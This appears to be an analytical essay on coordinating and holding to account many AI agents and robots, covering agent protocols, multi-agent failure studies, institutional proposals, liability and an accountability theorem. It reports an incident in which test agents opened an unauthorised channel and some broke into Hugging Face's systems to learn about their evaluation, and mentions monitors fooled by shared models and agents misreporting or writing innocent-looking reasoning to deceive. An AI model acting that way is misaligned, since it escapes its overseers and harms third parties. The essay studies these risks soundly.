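That group deliberately started with the easiest problem. Its members discussed how to allocate tasks among robots, but some argued that a fleet need not reveal each robot's abilities and availability to outsiders. They left out task management and settled on a setup message and a status message, which includes the robot's next destination. MassRobotics explains that the standard supplies information for decisions but does not make them or send robots instructions.

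Robots need more than status messages to decide which one gives way. Suppose two robots are 20 metres apart in an aisle wide enough for one, moving towards each other, each at one metre a second. Each can calculate from the other's messages that they will meet in ten seconds. But if both stop, they block the aisle, and if both back out and try again, they may meet again. They need a rule, for example that the robot with the lighter load reverses.

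O'Shei makes the same point about the new standard and adds a commercial worry that makers might use it only to broadcast their robots' positions, while reserving traffic management for their own closed systems. Buyers would then have robots that could share their positions but not negotiate routes with one another.

Robotics 24/7's *What Is the MassRobotics AMR Interoperability Standard?* reports that in 2022 the working group's members were already planning a second version to stop too many robots from choosing the same route at once. A newer working group wants robots to communicate what they are trying to do as well as where they are. In TechNewsWorld's example, a robot working in a pharmaceutical plant tells an approaching robot whether it will move soon, and the second robot waits or takes another route. This is an improvement, but it works because another route exists. In the narrow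 aisle, the robots would still need a rule even if they had complete information about each other's plans.

Other systems do more to coordinate routes. VDA 5050, a German industry standard, lets a central controller send orders to vehicles from different makers. Open-RMF, a free software framework, lets each fleet plan its own routes and negotiate with the others. In *Vda5050 (#23)*, a forum discussion that Achllle started in 2021, an Open-RMF developer describes how this works. Each fleet predicts where its robots will be, and a shared schedule checks the predictions for conflicts and notifies the fleets involved, which then negotiate directly. A robot that cannot change its route gets exclusive use of a stretch of floor until it reports that it has left.

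The developer argues that VDA 5050 has no way to resolve the conflict when two self-navigating robots meet at a bottleneck. Achllle disagrees, saying that the central controller can revise the later part of a robot's route. The developer replies that this applies only to vehicles that follow set paths. Their exchange does not show which approach works better, because it concerns the 2021 version of VDA 5050 and the developer was describing his own project.

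Negotiation also depends on honest reporting. If robot A needs 10 seconds to back out of the aisle and robot B needs 30, A should give way. But A's maker could program it to claim it needs 60 seconds. B would then give way instead, and the warehouse would lose 20 seconds. A warehouse owner who noticed this could remove that maker's robots. Software agents that deal with strangers over the internet usually have no common owner who can remove a dishonest one.

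### One task through two protocols

Agents have their own shared standards, called agent protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to send 40 boxes to a customer. The agent could use MCP to check the company's stock database and A2A to ask a courier company's agent to collect the boxes.

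| Step | Checking the stock through MCP | Booking the courier through A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent's software requests a list of the database's tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs | The agent reads the courier agent's "Agent Card", a file that lists its skills, its address and the sign-in methods it accepts |
| Authentication | A remote database can require a token that grants limited access; MCP makes this optional | The agent obtains credentials outside the protocol and attaches them to its messages |
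| Request | The software calls the stock-checking tool with the product's code | The agent sends a message describing the job, and the courier's agent can open a task |
| Result | The database returns the stock level or an error | The courier's agent reports progress and returns a booking |

A2A has a status for tasks that need more information, so the courier's agent could ask whether 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. would suit. The protocol carries the question and the answer but has no rule for choosing between the times. It also doesn't guarantee that the van will arrive. A task can have the status "completed" as soon as the courier's agent has issued the booking, so the office manager can't tell from that status whether the courier will keep the booking.

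Each protocol started at a single company and now has a neutral host. Google published A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Competing companies take part in both projects, which makes it harder for any one of them to change a protocol for its own benefit. These bodies maintain the technical specifications, but they do not supervise the agents that use the protocols or settle disputes between the agents' owners.

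Several questions about trust remain open. A publisher can sign an Agent Card to show where the card came from, but the signature does not show that the publisher is honest or that the agent is any good. An access token shows that an agent may use a service, but it does not show whether a person approved a particular purchase.

Permission becomes harder to check when agents pass work on. Suppose the office manager set a limit of $200, and the courier's agent hires a van through a third company's agent. Neither MCP nor A2A by itself gives the van company a standard way to check the manager's limit. MCP also forbids a server from passing the token it received to another service, a sensible precaution that stops one agent's permission from spreading unnoticed. Google's separate Agent Payments Protocol is meant to fill part of this gap with signed records of what a buyer authorised. If the boxes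 go missing, who pays depends on the three companies' contracts and the law, since neither MCP nor A2A assigns liability.

Tomašev and colleagues consider protocols for exchanging messages between agents critical to patchwork AGI, in which general ability comes from a network of agents. They also warn that if standards make connecting agents almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. Better messaging could then make the other coordination problems more urgent.

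### Experiments on agents that work together

Agents often fail to coordinate even when their messages arrive and they share a goal. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types, and people who independently classified the same records agreed closely.

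About a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents. In one case, an agent learned that a service required a phone number as the username but did not tell the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in the wrong way. Most of the other failures came from how the team was designed, such as unclear roles, and the rest from poor checking of results. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a better message format would not have prevented the login failure, because the agent never sent the information.

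Coordination is harder in a market because the agents' owners want different things. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, compare offers and pay. With ideal search results, the leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer.

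In such a market, a business would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its service. The experiment therefore shows how agents can complete deals without choosing good ones. It provides less evidence about whether agents keep their promises, since a deal ended when the customer's agent paid.

Mixing models from different developers might make coordination harder. Kim and colleagues' small test of mixed teams had no consistent result. The agents in the test shared a goal, so it can't show whether one developer's agent would keep an agreement with another developer's agent when breaking it would benefit the first agent's owner.

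Agents can also coordinate without anyone providing a protocol. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face's systems to learn about the evaluation.

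This is stronger evidence of ability to coordinate than the laboratory experiments, because nobody had designed the team. It is weak evidence about tools from different builders, since all the agents took part in one company's tests. It also shows that better coordination isn't always desirable, because agents that divided up work more efficiently would be more useful to their owners but also more dangerous if they pursued a goal nobody had approved.

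### Why an agent would keep its word

Two agents that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to behave honestly. Suppose two companies' agents swap computing time every day. Each gains 3 units from an honest swap, but an agent that takes its partner's time and gives nothing back gains 5. If the victim never deals with the cheat again, the cheat gains only those 5 units in total. Two or more honest swaps would bring at least 6, so an agent that expects to make that many does better by being honest.

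If the cheat can return the next day under a new name, it could collect 5 units every day, and honesty would be the better strategy only if each new identity reduced that gain by more than 2 units. Törnberg raises this problem with human institutions that rely on reputation, because people can copy and replace agents or change their identities. He would therefore hold a person or organisation accountable for each agent and keep records of what the agent did and which model it ran on.

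Making agents more capable would not necessarily solve the problem. An agent might understand that both sides would gain from years of honest swaps, but that it could gain more by cheating under a series of names. It might also be better at hiding its identity. Whether it hid its identity would depend partly on what its developer had trained it to care about, but a partner would still need some reason to believe that it cared about dealing honestly.

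### Whether a superintelligence would cooperate

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that today's way of building AI can produce systems that cooperate well. They argue that developers train AI as if nobody would react to it. A model learns from fixed text and takes fixed tests, whereas people, institutions and other AIs change in response to what it does.

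The paper uses "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a society finds good patterns of behaviour and avoids bad ones. Many situations have several stable patterns, as when the two self-driving cars could both pull left or both pull right. Cooperation in this sense can include competition, if competition leads to a good result.

Trivedi and colleagues express the problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI that learns from rewards, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′. This probability does not depend on the AI's policy, π, which is the rule the AI uses to choose actions. Once others react to the policy, the probability does depend on π and becomes *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). An AI that exploits a pattern in past data gives others a reason to behave differently, which can destroy the pattern.

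In one of their examples, competing AIs make spare restaurant bookings. If 100 diners want 50 tables and each diner's AI makes one request, every diner has a 50% chance of a table. An AI might learn from past data that a second request would raise its user's chance to about 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). But if every AI makes a second request, there are 200 requests for 50 tables, and each has only a 25% chance. A diner's chance of a table then falls to about 44% (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). About six diners get two tables, so unless their AIs cancel in time, about six tables stand empty while other diners have none.

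Past data predicted 75%, but diners get 44%, a difference the paper calls a train-test-deploy gap. The gap could widen as others adapt, for example if diners book earlier, restaurants overbook, or rival AIs make a third request. AI developers can change a model within days, while new laws and customs take months or years, so people may always be responding to the previous version of a model.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that giving each AI the right goal, which many safety researchers concentrate on, is not enough, because an AI can follow its instructions perfectly and still contribute to a bad collective result, as the booking AIs do. They also argue that changes after release are often strategic responses rather than random noise, whereas others treat them as a technical problem and try to make models more robust. Finally, they question whether greater ability will bring cooperation in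 the way it brought better reasoning and coding. A more capable AI may exploit patterns harder, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to react.

This is a good argument against judging AI only by fixed tests, but the claim about superintelligence is weaker. The paper's extreme case is an AI that can predict everything except how others will respond to its own release. Such an AI would obviously have trouble cooperating, but only because the paper defines it as unable to predict those responses. Human writing contains many examples of people reacting to one another, including economists' accounts of congestion and price wars. A very capable model might learn from them that its rivals would also make spare bookings, and propose a limit on such bookings.

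The historical evidence is also inconclusive. The paper cites pricing algorithms and the 2010 flash crash, but the programs involved could not understand the collective problem or discuss it. Understanding would not be enough, though, because an AI that foresaw the empty tables would still lose out if it made one request while its rivals made two. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test AI among others that adapt, and to design the institutions around it as well as the model itself. They expect present methods to keep working for many narrow tasks where few people respond to what the AI does.

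### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a future network of agents. Market rules would shape what agents can do and what they gain from it. Safeguards inside each agent would make it individually safer. Monitors would watch the network as a whole, and regulators would have legal powers over the people and companies involved.

Suppose a group of agents starts buying far more computing power than its tasks require. A market rule could limit how much any group may buy. If the agents got around the limit, a monitor might detect this and send a command to stop, and each agent's own safeguards should make it obey. Regulators could fine the owners afterwards.

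The framework's designers acknowledge that the layers protect one another only if they tend to fail in different cases. Research on shared mistakes suggests this condition will be hard to meet. If the monitor ran on the same base model as the agents, for instance, a trick that fooled the agents might also fool the monitor.

The most demanding of the proposed market rules is insulation. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world.

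If agents produced a million such actions a day and each check took one minute, checking them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day. Most of them would see almost nothing wrong and might soon approve actions without reading them. A workable version would probably have to let small actions through automatically, which would leave a way to do harm through many of them.

Companies adopted MCP because it lets agents reach real databases and services, so an insulated market would have to replace or restrict connections that people already find useful. The framework is more plausible for new markets whose operators can set conditions for entry, as an exchange decides who may trade on it. Tomašev and colleagues present it as preparation for a large future network, not as a system they have built and tested.

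### Institutions for agents

Törnberg starts from research on how people cooperate. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, for example, studied communities that sustain cooperation through rules about membership, monitoring, penalties and disputes. Such rules could help two fishing fleets keep an agreement by specifying who may fish, who counts the catch and what happens to a fleet that takes too much.

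Törnberg draws on this and other research to derive seven principles for institutions in which AI agents take part. He illustrates them with scientific publishing, because agents can already write and review papers.

| Principle | What it could mean for a journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Anyone who submits papers has to earn credits by reviewing other people's |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
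| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and its importance affects only its ranking |
| Independent viewpoints | Reviewers come from different operators, and from different model families where possible, and record their views before seeing one another's |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and a correction also reaches later papers that relied on the finding |
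| Human direction | People set priorities and acceptable risks, and agents choose how to do the work |
| Learning and adaptation | The journal revises its rules as evidence about them comes in |

The first of these principles addresses a problem of scale. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator whose agents submit 1,000 papers needs 3,000 reviews. Under a credit system, that operator has to supply as many reviews as it uses. But agents could earn credits by writing superficial reviews or praising one another's papers. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which would help but also add to reviewers' work.

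Some of the principles can conflict. A rule that promotes editors with good records may concentrate power among those who agree with the existing editors. More communication can help agents divide up work, but it can also lead them to settle too early on the same wrong answer. Törnberg acknowledges these conflicts and treats institutional design as a matter of trade-offs. He also notes that agents can develop informal practices that the people who wrote the official rules did not anticipate, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did.

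The principles have more support from studies of people than from studies of AI. Törnberg presents them as hypotheses, since agents may not respond to rewards and penalties as people do. He describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that implements five of the seven principles. This shows that programmers can turn the principles into working rules, but not that the rules produce better science or safer behaviour.

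He proposes testing them by giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. Agents suit such experiments better than people because a researcher can start every group with identical copies. For instance, one group might review papers voluntarily, while another had to earn credits. If the second group found more of the errors the researcher had planted in the papers, the credits would be the likely reason.

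Using identical copies of one model makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the main difficulty in coordinating tools from different builders. A rule that works among a thousand copies might fail when half the agents come from a rival developer. Agents also gain very little by breaking the rules of an experimental journal. A more demanding test would mix models from several developers, let the models' owners win real money by cheating, and allow agents to return under new names.

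## How people can understand many tools and answer for them

Rules for agents work only if somebody can find out when an agent has broken them. Understanding even one tool is hard, and tools can behave differently together than they do alone. Someone who understands each of ten tools still has 45 pairs to consider. A thousand tools form 499,500 pairs, and larger groups can behave differently from pairs.

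Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some failures arise only when agents interact. Testing tools one at a time can miss these failures. Every agent can pass its own checks while nobody checks whether the final result is what the user wanted.

### One order and four parties

Suppose a teacher asks her AI assistant to order 30 lunches for a school trip and tells it that one child has a severe peanut allergy. The assistant asks a caterer's agent for 30 lunches with "no peanuts". The caterer's order form has a separate allergy field that alerts a cook when filled in. The assistant leaves it empty, so the caterer's agent treats "no peanuts" as a preference. When the kitchen runs out of a sauce, the agent chooses another that has no peanuts in its recipe but may contain traces of them. The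 child becomes seriously ill.

| Party | What it knew | How it could have prevented the harm | What it might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | That the child had an allergy, but not what the assistant wrote | By reading the order first, if the assistant showed it to her | Approving an order without checking it |
| Assistant's company | That its assistant shortens requests | By making the assistant pass on all medical details | The missing allergy |
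| Caterer | That the sauce might contain traces of peanut, but not that anyone had an allergy | By having its agent ask why the customer wanted no peanuts | Failing to ask, and serving the sauce |
| Developer of the assistant's base model | That its model sometimes omits details, but nothing about this order | By training the model better or warning the companies that use it | Any flaw it knew about and did not disclose |

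Each party can point to something another could have done. This is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to make any one of them answer for it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. She pointed out that computer systems are usually the work of groups, and often include components from other groups.

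Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has changed because companies now rent many of these components as online services, which the supplier still controls and can alter at any time. Some exam-monitoring software for universities, for example, repackages Amazon's facial recognition, so a flaw in Amazon's service could affect students who have never dealt with Amazon. The companies involved can also change from one use to the next.

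They call the limit of what a party can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. In the lunch example, the base-model developer knows how it trained the model but not that teachers use it to order food. The assistant's company knows how its customers use the assistant but probably not how the developer trained the model. A good risk assessment needs both kinds of information, so perhaps nobody can carry one out.

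Large suppliers also write contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use their services. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has looked at who actually influenced the use of personal data, rather than relying on such contracts. It generally makes each party responsible only for the stages it influenced. By the same reasoning, the assistant's company would answer for the omitted allergy and the caterer for the sauce. This division is sensible, but it works less well if each company can show that its own part was reasonable.

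Naming a responsible person doesn't help much if that person had no real chance to intervene. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a hypothetical therapist who supervises several AI therapy chats at once and takes over only when software flags a problem. The therapist gets the blame when something goes wrong but has little control over the conversations. The teacher would be in a similar position if her assistant asked her to approve twenty pages of order details.

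### Which agent acted, and for whom

An investigator first has to find out which agent acted and who was behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Chan compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. Identifiers seem most worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact people.

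In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest linking the identifier to a description of the underlying model, the instance's tools and permissions, and the people and companies involved. The caterer could then refuse orders from an agent that nobody had vouched for. After an accident, a regulator could ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

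A useful identifier for an AI agent has to lead to whoever gave the agent its task, and a name in a log is not enough for that. Arbel and colleagues compare this requirement to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. In their story about the misused home network, the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", but they warn against concluding that Anthropic told it to break in, because it may have been acting for another company.

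*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that criminals could steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. A website that serves both agents and ordinary programs may also struggle to require identifiers, since ordinary programs have none. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can leave the identifier off. Cloud companies might notice a large fleet of unidentified agents from the computing power it used, but they could miss a small one. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to know whether such schemes would work on a large scale.

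### What the records show

Activity logs record what an agent received and what it did. The assistant's log would show that the teacher mentioned the allergy and that the assistant left it out of the order. The caterer's log would show a routine order and a change of sauce. Reid and colleagues warn that there may be no single complete record of a multi-agent task. An investigator would need both logs and some way to match them, such as a shared order number.

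The company running an agent can normally read its log, and each outside service can record its own dealings with the agent. Wider access would threaten privacy, because a full record of what someone's assistant does could reveal much about their life. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest keeping more detail for riskier activities and limiting who can see it. The public might see only totals, while an investigator with good reason could see names. The researchers note that US regulators already collect identifying information about people who trade above a certain volume.

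Many business customers want the opposite, and some AI providers offer them services that keep no logs or keep them only briefly. Chan and colleagues mention a Google service that kept logs for 72 hours. If the school complained a week after the trip, such a log would already be gone.

Software can also monitor agents as they act, without storing everything they do. It might pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. A monitor that watches many agents can also detect patterns that don't appear in any single agent's log. One agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so together could overwhelm a bank. Real-time monitoring works only for problems that software can recognise immediately, so it would miss a mistake in an order for 30 lunches with no peanuts, because the order looks safe.

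People would learn more about this accident from the messages between the agents. Agents often write to each other in ordinary language, which people can read but other agents can misinterpret. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields instead. If the caterer's form had rejected any order that left the allergy question blank, the assistant would have had to answer it. But both companies have to use the same form, and a form covers only what its designers thought of. Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents could turn into a shorthand that people cannot follow.

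As with checks on an insulated market, people may receive too many messages to read. They would probably use AI to summarise the messages, and the summary could omit the same kind of detail that the assistant left out.

### Reasoning and internals

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. These steps might show that the assistant noticed the allergy but treated "no peanuts" as an adequate summary. The model's developer can usually read this reasoning, and the assistant's company sometimes can, but the caterer normally can't.

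A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it reached its decision. Reid and colleagues list agents acting inconsistently with their stated reasoning as a common cause of failure in multi-agent systems. They also warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. Readable reasoning could be one of these properties, since a developer might find that a model works better or costs less to run when its intermediate steps are not in plain language.

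Researchers can also try to work out which patterns inside a model led to an output. The developer of a closed model controls who can do this, while anyone with enough skill and computing power can examine an open-weight model. Inspection might explain why the assistant dropped the word "allergy", and the developer could then correct the fault in every product built on that model. It would reveal nothing about the caterer's rule for replacing sauces. Cobbe and colleagues similarly argue that explanations of AI models cannot account for the people and procedures around those models.

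For the lunch accident, two short logs are therefore probably more useful than inspecting a model's internals. Inspection would matter more if somebody suspected that the assistant had left out the allergy deliberately, because an agent that meant to deceive people could write innocent-looking messages and reasoning.

### A theorem about accountability

All these methods assume that responsibility exists and investigators only have to find it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that this assumption fails once AIs become autonomous enough. Their "horizon" is a level of autonomy, whereas Cobbe and colleagues use the word for the limit of what a party can see. Above that level, they argue, nobody can divide responsibility among individual people and AIs in a way that meets four conditions:

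1. A participant bears responsibility only if its actions affected the outcome.
2. A participant's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome that it could foresee when it acted.
3. At least one participant bears a significant share.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and AIs influence one another in a loop. For instance, a doctor reads an AI's recommendation, and her response changes what the AI recommends next. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often the AI acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The AI's autonomy is the product of the two scores, so an AI that scores 0.8 and 0.9 has an autonomy of 0.72.

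Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI in these loops, and *n* the number of participants in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend on the whole loop, and that no participant can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second condition, no participant's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. All the shares together are then at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 100% when

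Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

With three participants, this threshold is about 0.67. Here is how the calculation works in the paper's own examples:

| Example | Lowest autonomy | Largest possible share for each participant | Total for three participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors using medical AIs | 0.175 | 82.5% | 247.5% |
| Traders using trading AIs | 0.621 | 37.9% | 113.7% |
| The same trading AIs with more autonomy | 0.700 | 30% | 90% |

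Only the last example crosses the threshold, leaving 10% of the responsibility with nobody. The theorem does not apply to a fourth example, AIs that help elected officials, because the officials review the AIs' work without sending anything back, so there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this confirms only that the mathematics is consistent, not that it describes real systems.

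The second condition is far too strict, even where no AI is involved. Suppose a driver looks at her phone, which creates a one-in-a-thousand risk of hitting somebody, and she does hit somebody. Under this condition she could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the condition with the legal idea that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm, but that probability is different from the risk of harm beforehand. Even though the crash was unlikely, it may be almost certain afterwards that looking at her phone caused it.

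The same problem undermines their claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. If three participants could each foresee a 1% risk, they could bear only 3% of the responsibility between them, however little autonomy the AIs had.

The proof also seems to have a gap. A step in the appendix limits what a participant can foresee to the outcome's overall probability plus an amount that depends on the participant's information, but the final limit, 1 − Λ, leaves out the overall probability without explanation. The omission matters because people can often foresee a kind of accident without predicting any particular one. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in a million orders and handles five million, its company can be more than 99% sure that at least one such mistake will happen.

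The conditions fit real deployments poorly in other ways. The theorem covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, but the companies that train and deploy the AIs are usually outside it, and they decide how the AIs behave and whether to release them. Some of the responsibility may also have to fall on software. In the medical example, where the loop contains one doctor and two AIs, the doctor can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility. The AIs must bear the rest, although they have no money to compensate a patient.

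The theorem also assumes that each loop settles into a stable state. That excludes runaway loops, such as the two pricing bots that pushed up the price of a textbook. The theorem does not apply to one-way chains either, such as the lunch order that passed from the teacher to the kitchen. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such chains are always governable, but the lunch order shows that they can still leave people unsure who should answer for an accident.

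They add that more transparency or oversight cannot solve the problem if autonomy stays the same. This is largely true by definition, because in their model anything that helps a supervisor predict an AI counts as a reduction in its autonomy. A company could give its supervisors better information without making its AIs do any less.

### Liability without fault

Dropping the second condition removes the contradiction. Many legal systems already do this for some kinds of harm by making people pay for damage they caused even if they took reasonable care. For instance, someone who keeps a tiger may have to compensate anyone it injures, however strong the cage was. If a court applied this rule to the lunch order, it could divide the cost between the assistant's company and the caterer without asking how well either could have predicted the accident.

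Tibebu and Shemtaga partly accept this. They say that a society with highly autonomous AIs could stop tying responsibility to foresight, but their example is an overseer who takes the blame without having affected the outcome. Liability without fault need not be so unfair, because a court can still require proof that the defendant contributed to the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga also mention joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the parties that caused an injury. The child's family could then recover everything from the caterer, which could seek a contribution from the assistant's company.

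The theorem therefore doesn't show that the law will be unable to assign responsibility for autonomous AIs. But if courts require proof that a company could have foreseen a particular harm, unpredictable AIs will leave some victims without compensation.

Liability without fault also has drawbacks. Companies would sometimes pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and might raise prices or withdraw useful products. Small companies would need insurance. The family would still have to find out which companies took part, which is one reason to want identifiers and logs. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes.

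### Agents that give and demand accounts

Compensation also does not explain what went wrong or prevent it from happening again. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that agents should be able to explain their actions to one another and to people, and to demand explanations in return. It draws on research about human institutions to describe a three-phase process in which one party gives an account, both discuss it, and the party that asked for it then decides on a remedy.

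Their fictional example is an earthquake rescue with robots from many countries. A robot carrying supplies gives way to another that is rescuing casualties, then meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. Its delivery arrives hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new map. It replies that its rules allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

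The operator lowers the limit to one hour and makes the mapping drones fly more often by postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that nobody asked a technician about the delay. Anyone who wants to reduce maintenance must now consult a technician first.

Accounts can supply information that logs lack. In the story, a log would show that the robot did not request a map, but the operator could correct the rule only after learning from an account that it existed. The story also shows how a remedy can cause the next accident. Cranefield and Oren warn that too many remedies could burden agents with bureaucracy, and they leave open how to limit new rules to the agents that need them.

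In the lunch example, the caterer's agent could ask why the customer wanted no peanuts, and the assistant could ask what the new sauce contained. Either exchange might take a second and prevent the accident. Agents could do this far more often than people could, although each question uses some resources. Cranefield and Oren discuss whether it is worth questioning a taxi driver who reached the airport 31 minutes late. That may depend on whether the passenger missed a flight.

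Their proposal is a research agenda that they have not tested in a working system. Its main weakness for tools from different builders is that every robot in the story tells the truth. A caterer's agent might not mention that the new sauce was cheaper. An agent could also give a sincere but wrong explanation, just as a model's written reasoning can differ from what it actually does. The other side would need independent records to check the agent's account.

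Punishing an agent would probably achieve little because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents' identities can be short-lived, and threats of dismissal or legal liability do not work on them as they do on employees. The accounts agents give one another can help people find and correct mistakes, but a person or company still has to bear the consequences.

### What legal duties reach

Laws on AI mostly place duties on particular companies. Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the EU's AI Act because a customer who used an AI service for an unintended purpose could have become responsible for how another company had trained it. The customer could not have met that duty, and the company that did the training might have had no such duty.

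The Act the EU adopted in 2024 partly corrects this by giving developers of general-purpose models duties of their own. They must document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and impose fines.

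These duties could help with the lunch order if the base model was known to omit details. The developer would have reason to warn the assistant's company, which could then test for the problem. But such warnings pass down the supply chain from a developer to its customers, and the caterer is not one of this developer's customers, so the warning might never reach it. The two supply chains meet only when one agent places an order with the other, which is where the accident happened.

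Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that each company document its own part and back it with certificates and contracts that others can rely on. This has the same limitation, since both companies' tools might perform exactly as promised. Their proposal to monitor outcomes after release comes closer to solving the problem. A single school might dismiss the accident as bad luck, but an independent body that collected reports from many schools and caterers might notice that assistants often turn allergies into preferences, even if neither company's tests had revealed it.

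The two companies could also agree on common rules before their agents deal with each other. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems controlled by one organisation, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. If both companies used the same ordering platform, its operator could require an answer about allergies, keep a joint record of each order and admit only agents that a named company answered for. The operator would have the information and the power to act, and courts could hold it responsible for careless rules. On the open internet, where an assistant may contact a caterer its company has never heard of, nobody is in that position.

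## Whether many systems are safer than one

Many AI systems are harder to coordinate and hold to account than one, but they could still be safer. If a single dominant system had bad goals, people would have nothing of similar strength to use against it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who modelled whether a leading AGI could disable its rivals, therefore think people should want the rivals to survive.

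### How many friendly systems people would need

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect people to be more likely to survive alongside the large population.

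Whether they are right depends on how many advocates people need. If there are 20 AGIs and their chances are independent, the probabilities are:

| Aligned AGIs needed | Chance that at least this many of 20 are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Whether many AGIs are safer than one depends on how many must advocate for people to keep people safe. Suppose each AGI independently has a 10% chance of being such an advocate. If one advocate is enough when there is only one AGI, people have a 10% chance of being safe. With 20 AGIs, that chance rises to about 13% if four advocates are enough, but falls to about 4% if five are needed.

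Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say only that people need a "critical mass" of aligned AGIs. That critical mass might be a fixed share of the population, so the number needed would grow with the total. If 5% of the AGIs have to be aligned, the chance of success rises from 88% with 20 AGIs to more than 99% with 200. If 25% have to be aligned, the same increase in population lowers the chance from 4% to almost nothing. A larger population makes the outcome more predictable, which helps people only if they need a smaller share of aligned AGIs than they can expect to get.

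The AGIs' chances of being aligned might also not be independent. If all 20 developers used the same training method, either all the AGIs might be aligned or none, and the chance of a good outcome would return to 10%. With partly correlated errors, the chance would fall somewhere in between. Correlation therefore lowers people's chance from 88% towards 10% if one advocate is enough, but raises it from 4% towards 10% if they need five.

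People might also survive without many advocates. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same if two evenly matched AGIs both wanted their support. But people would need to control something the AGIs wanted, and they might already have lost that control through gradual disempowerment.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict among AGIs. If four advocates are enough, people have a 13% chance with 20 AGIs, but a 25% risk that fighting among the AGIs would kill everyone would bring that back to 10%. If one advocate is enough, the risk from fighting would have to be almost 90% to cancel the advantage of having many AGIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AGIs, and they accept that a high enough risk of persistent conflict would reverse that preference.

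At these odds, the safest choice would be to build no power-seeking AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention this option but leave it out of their models.
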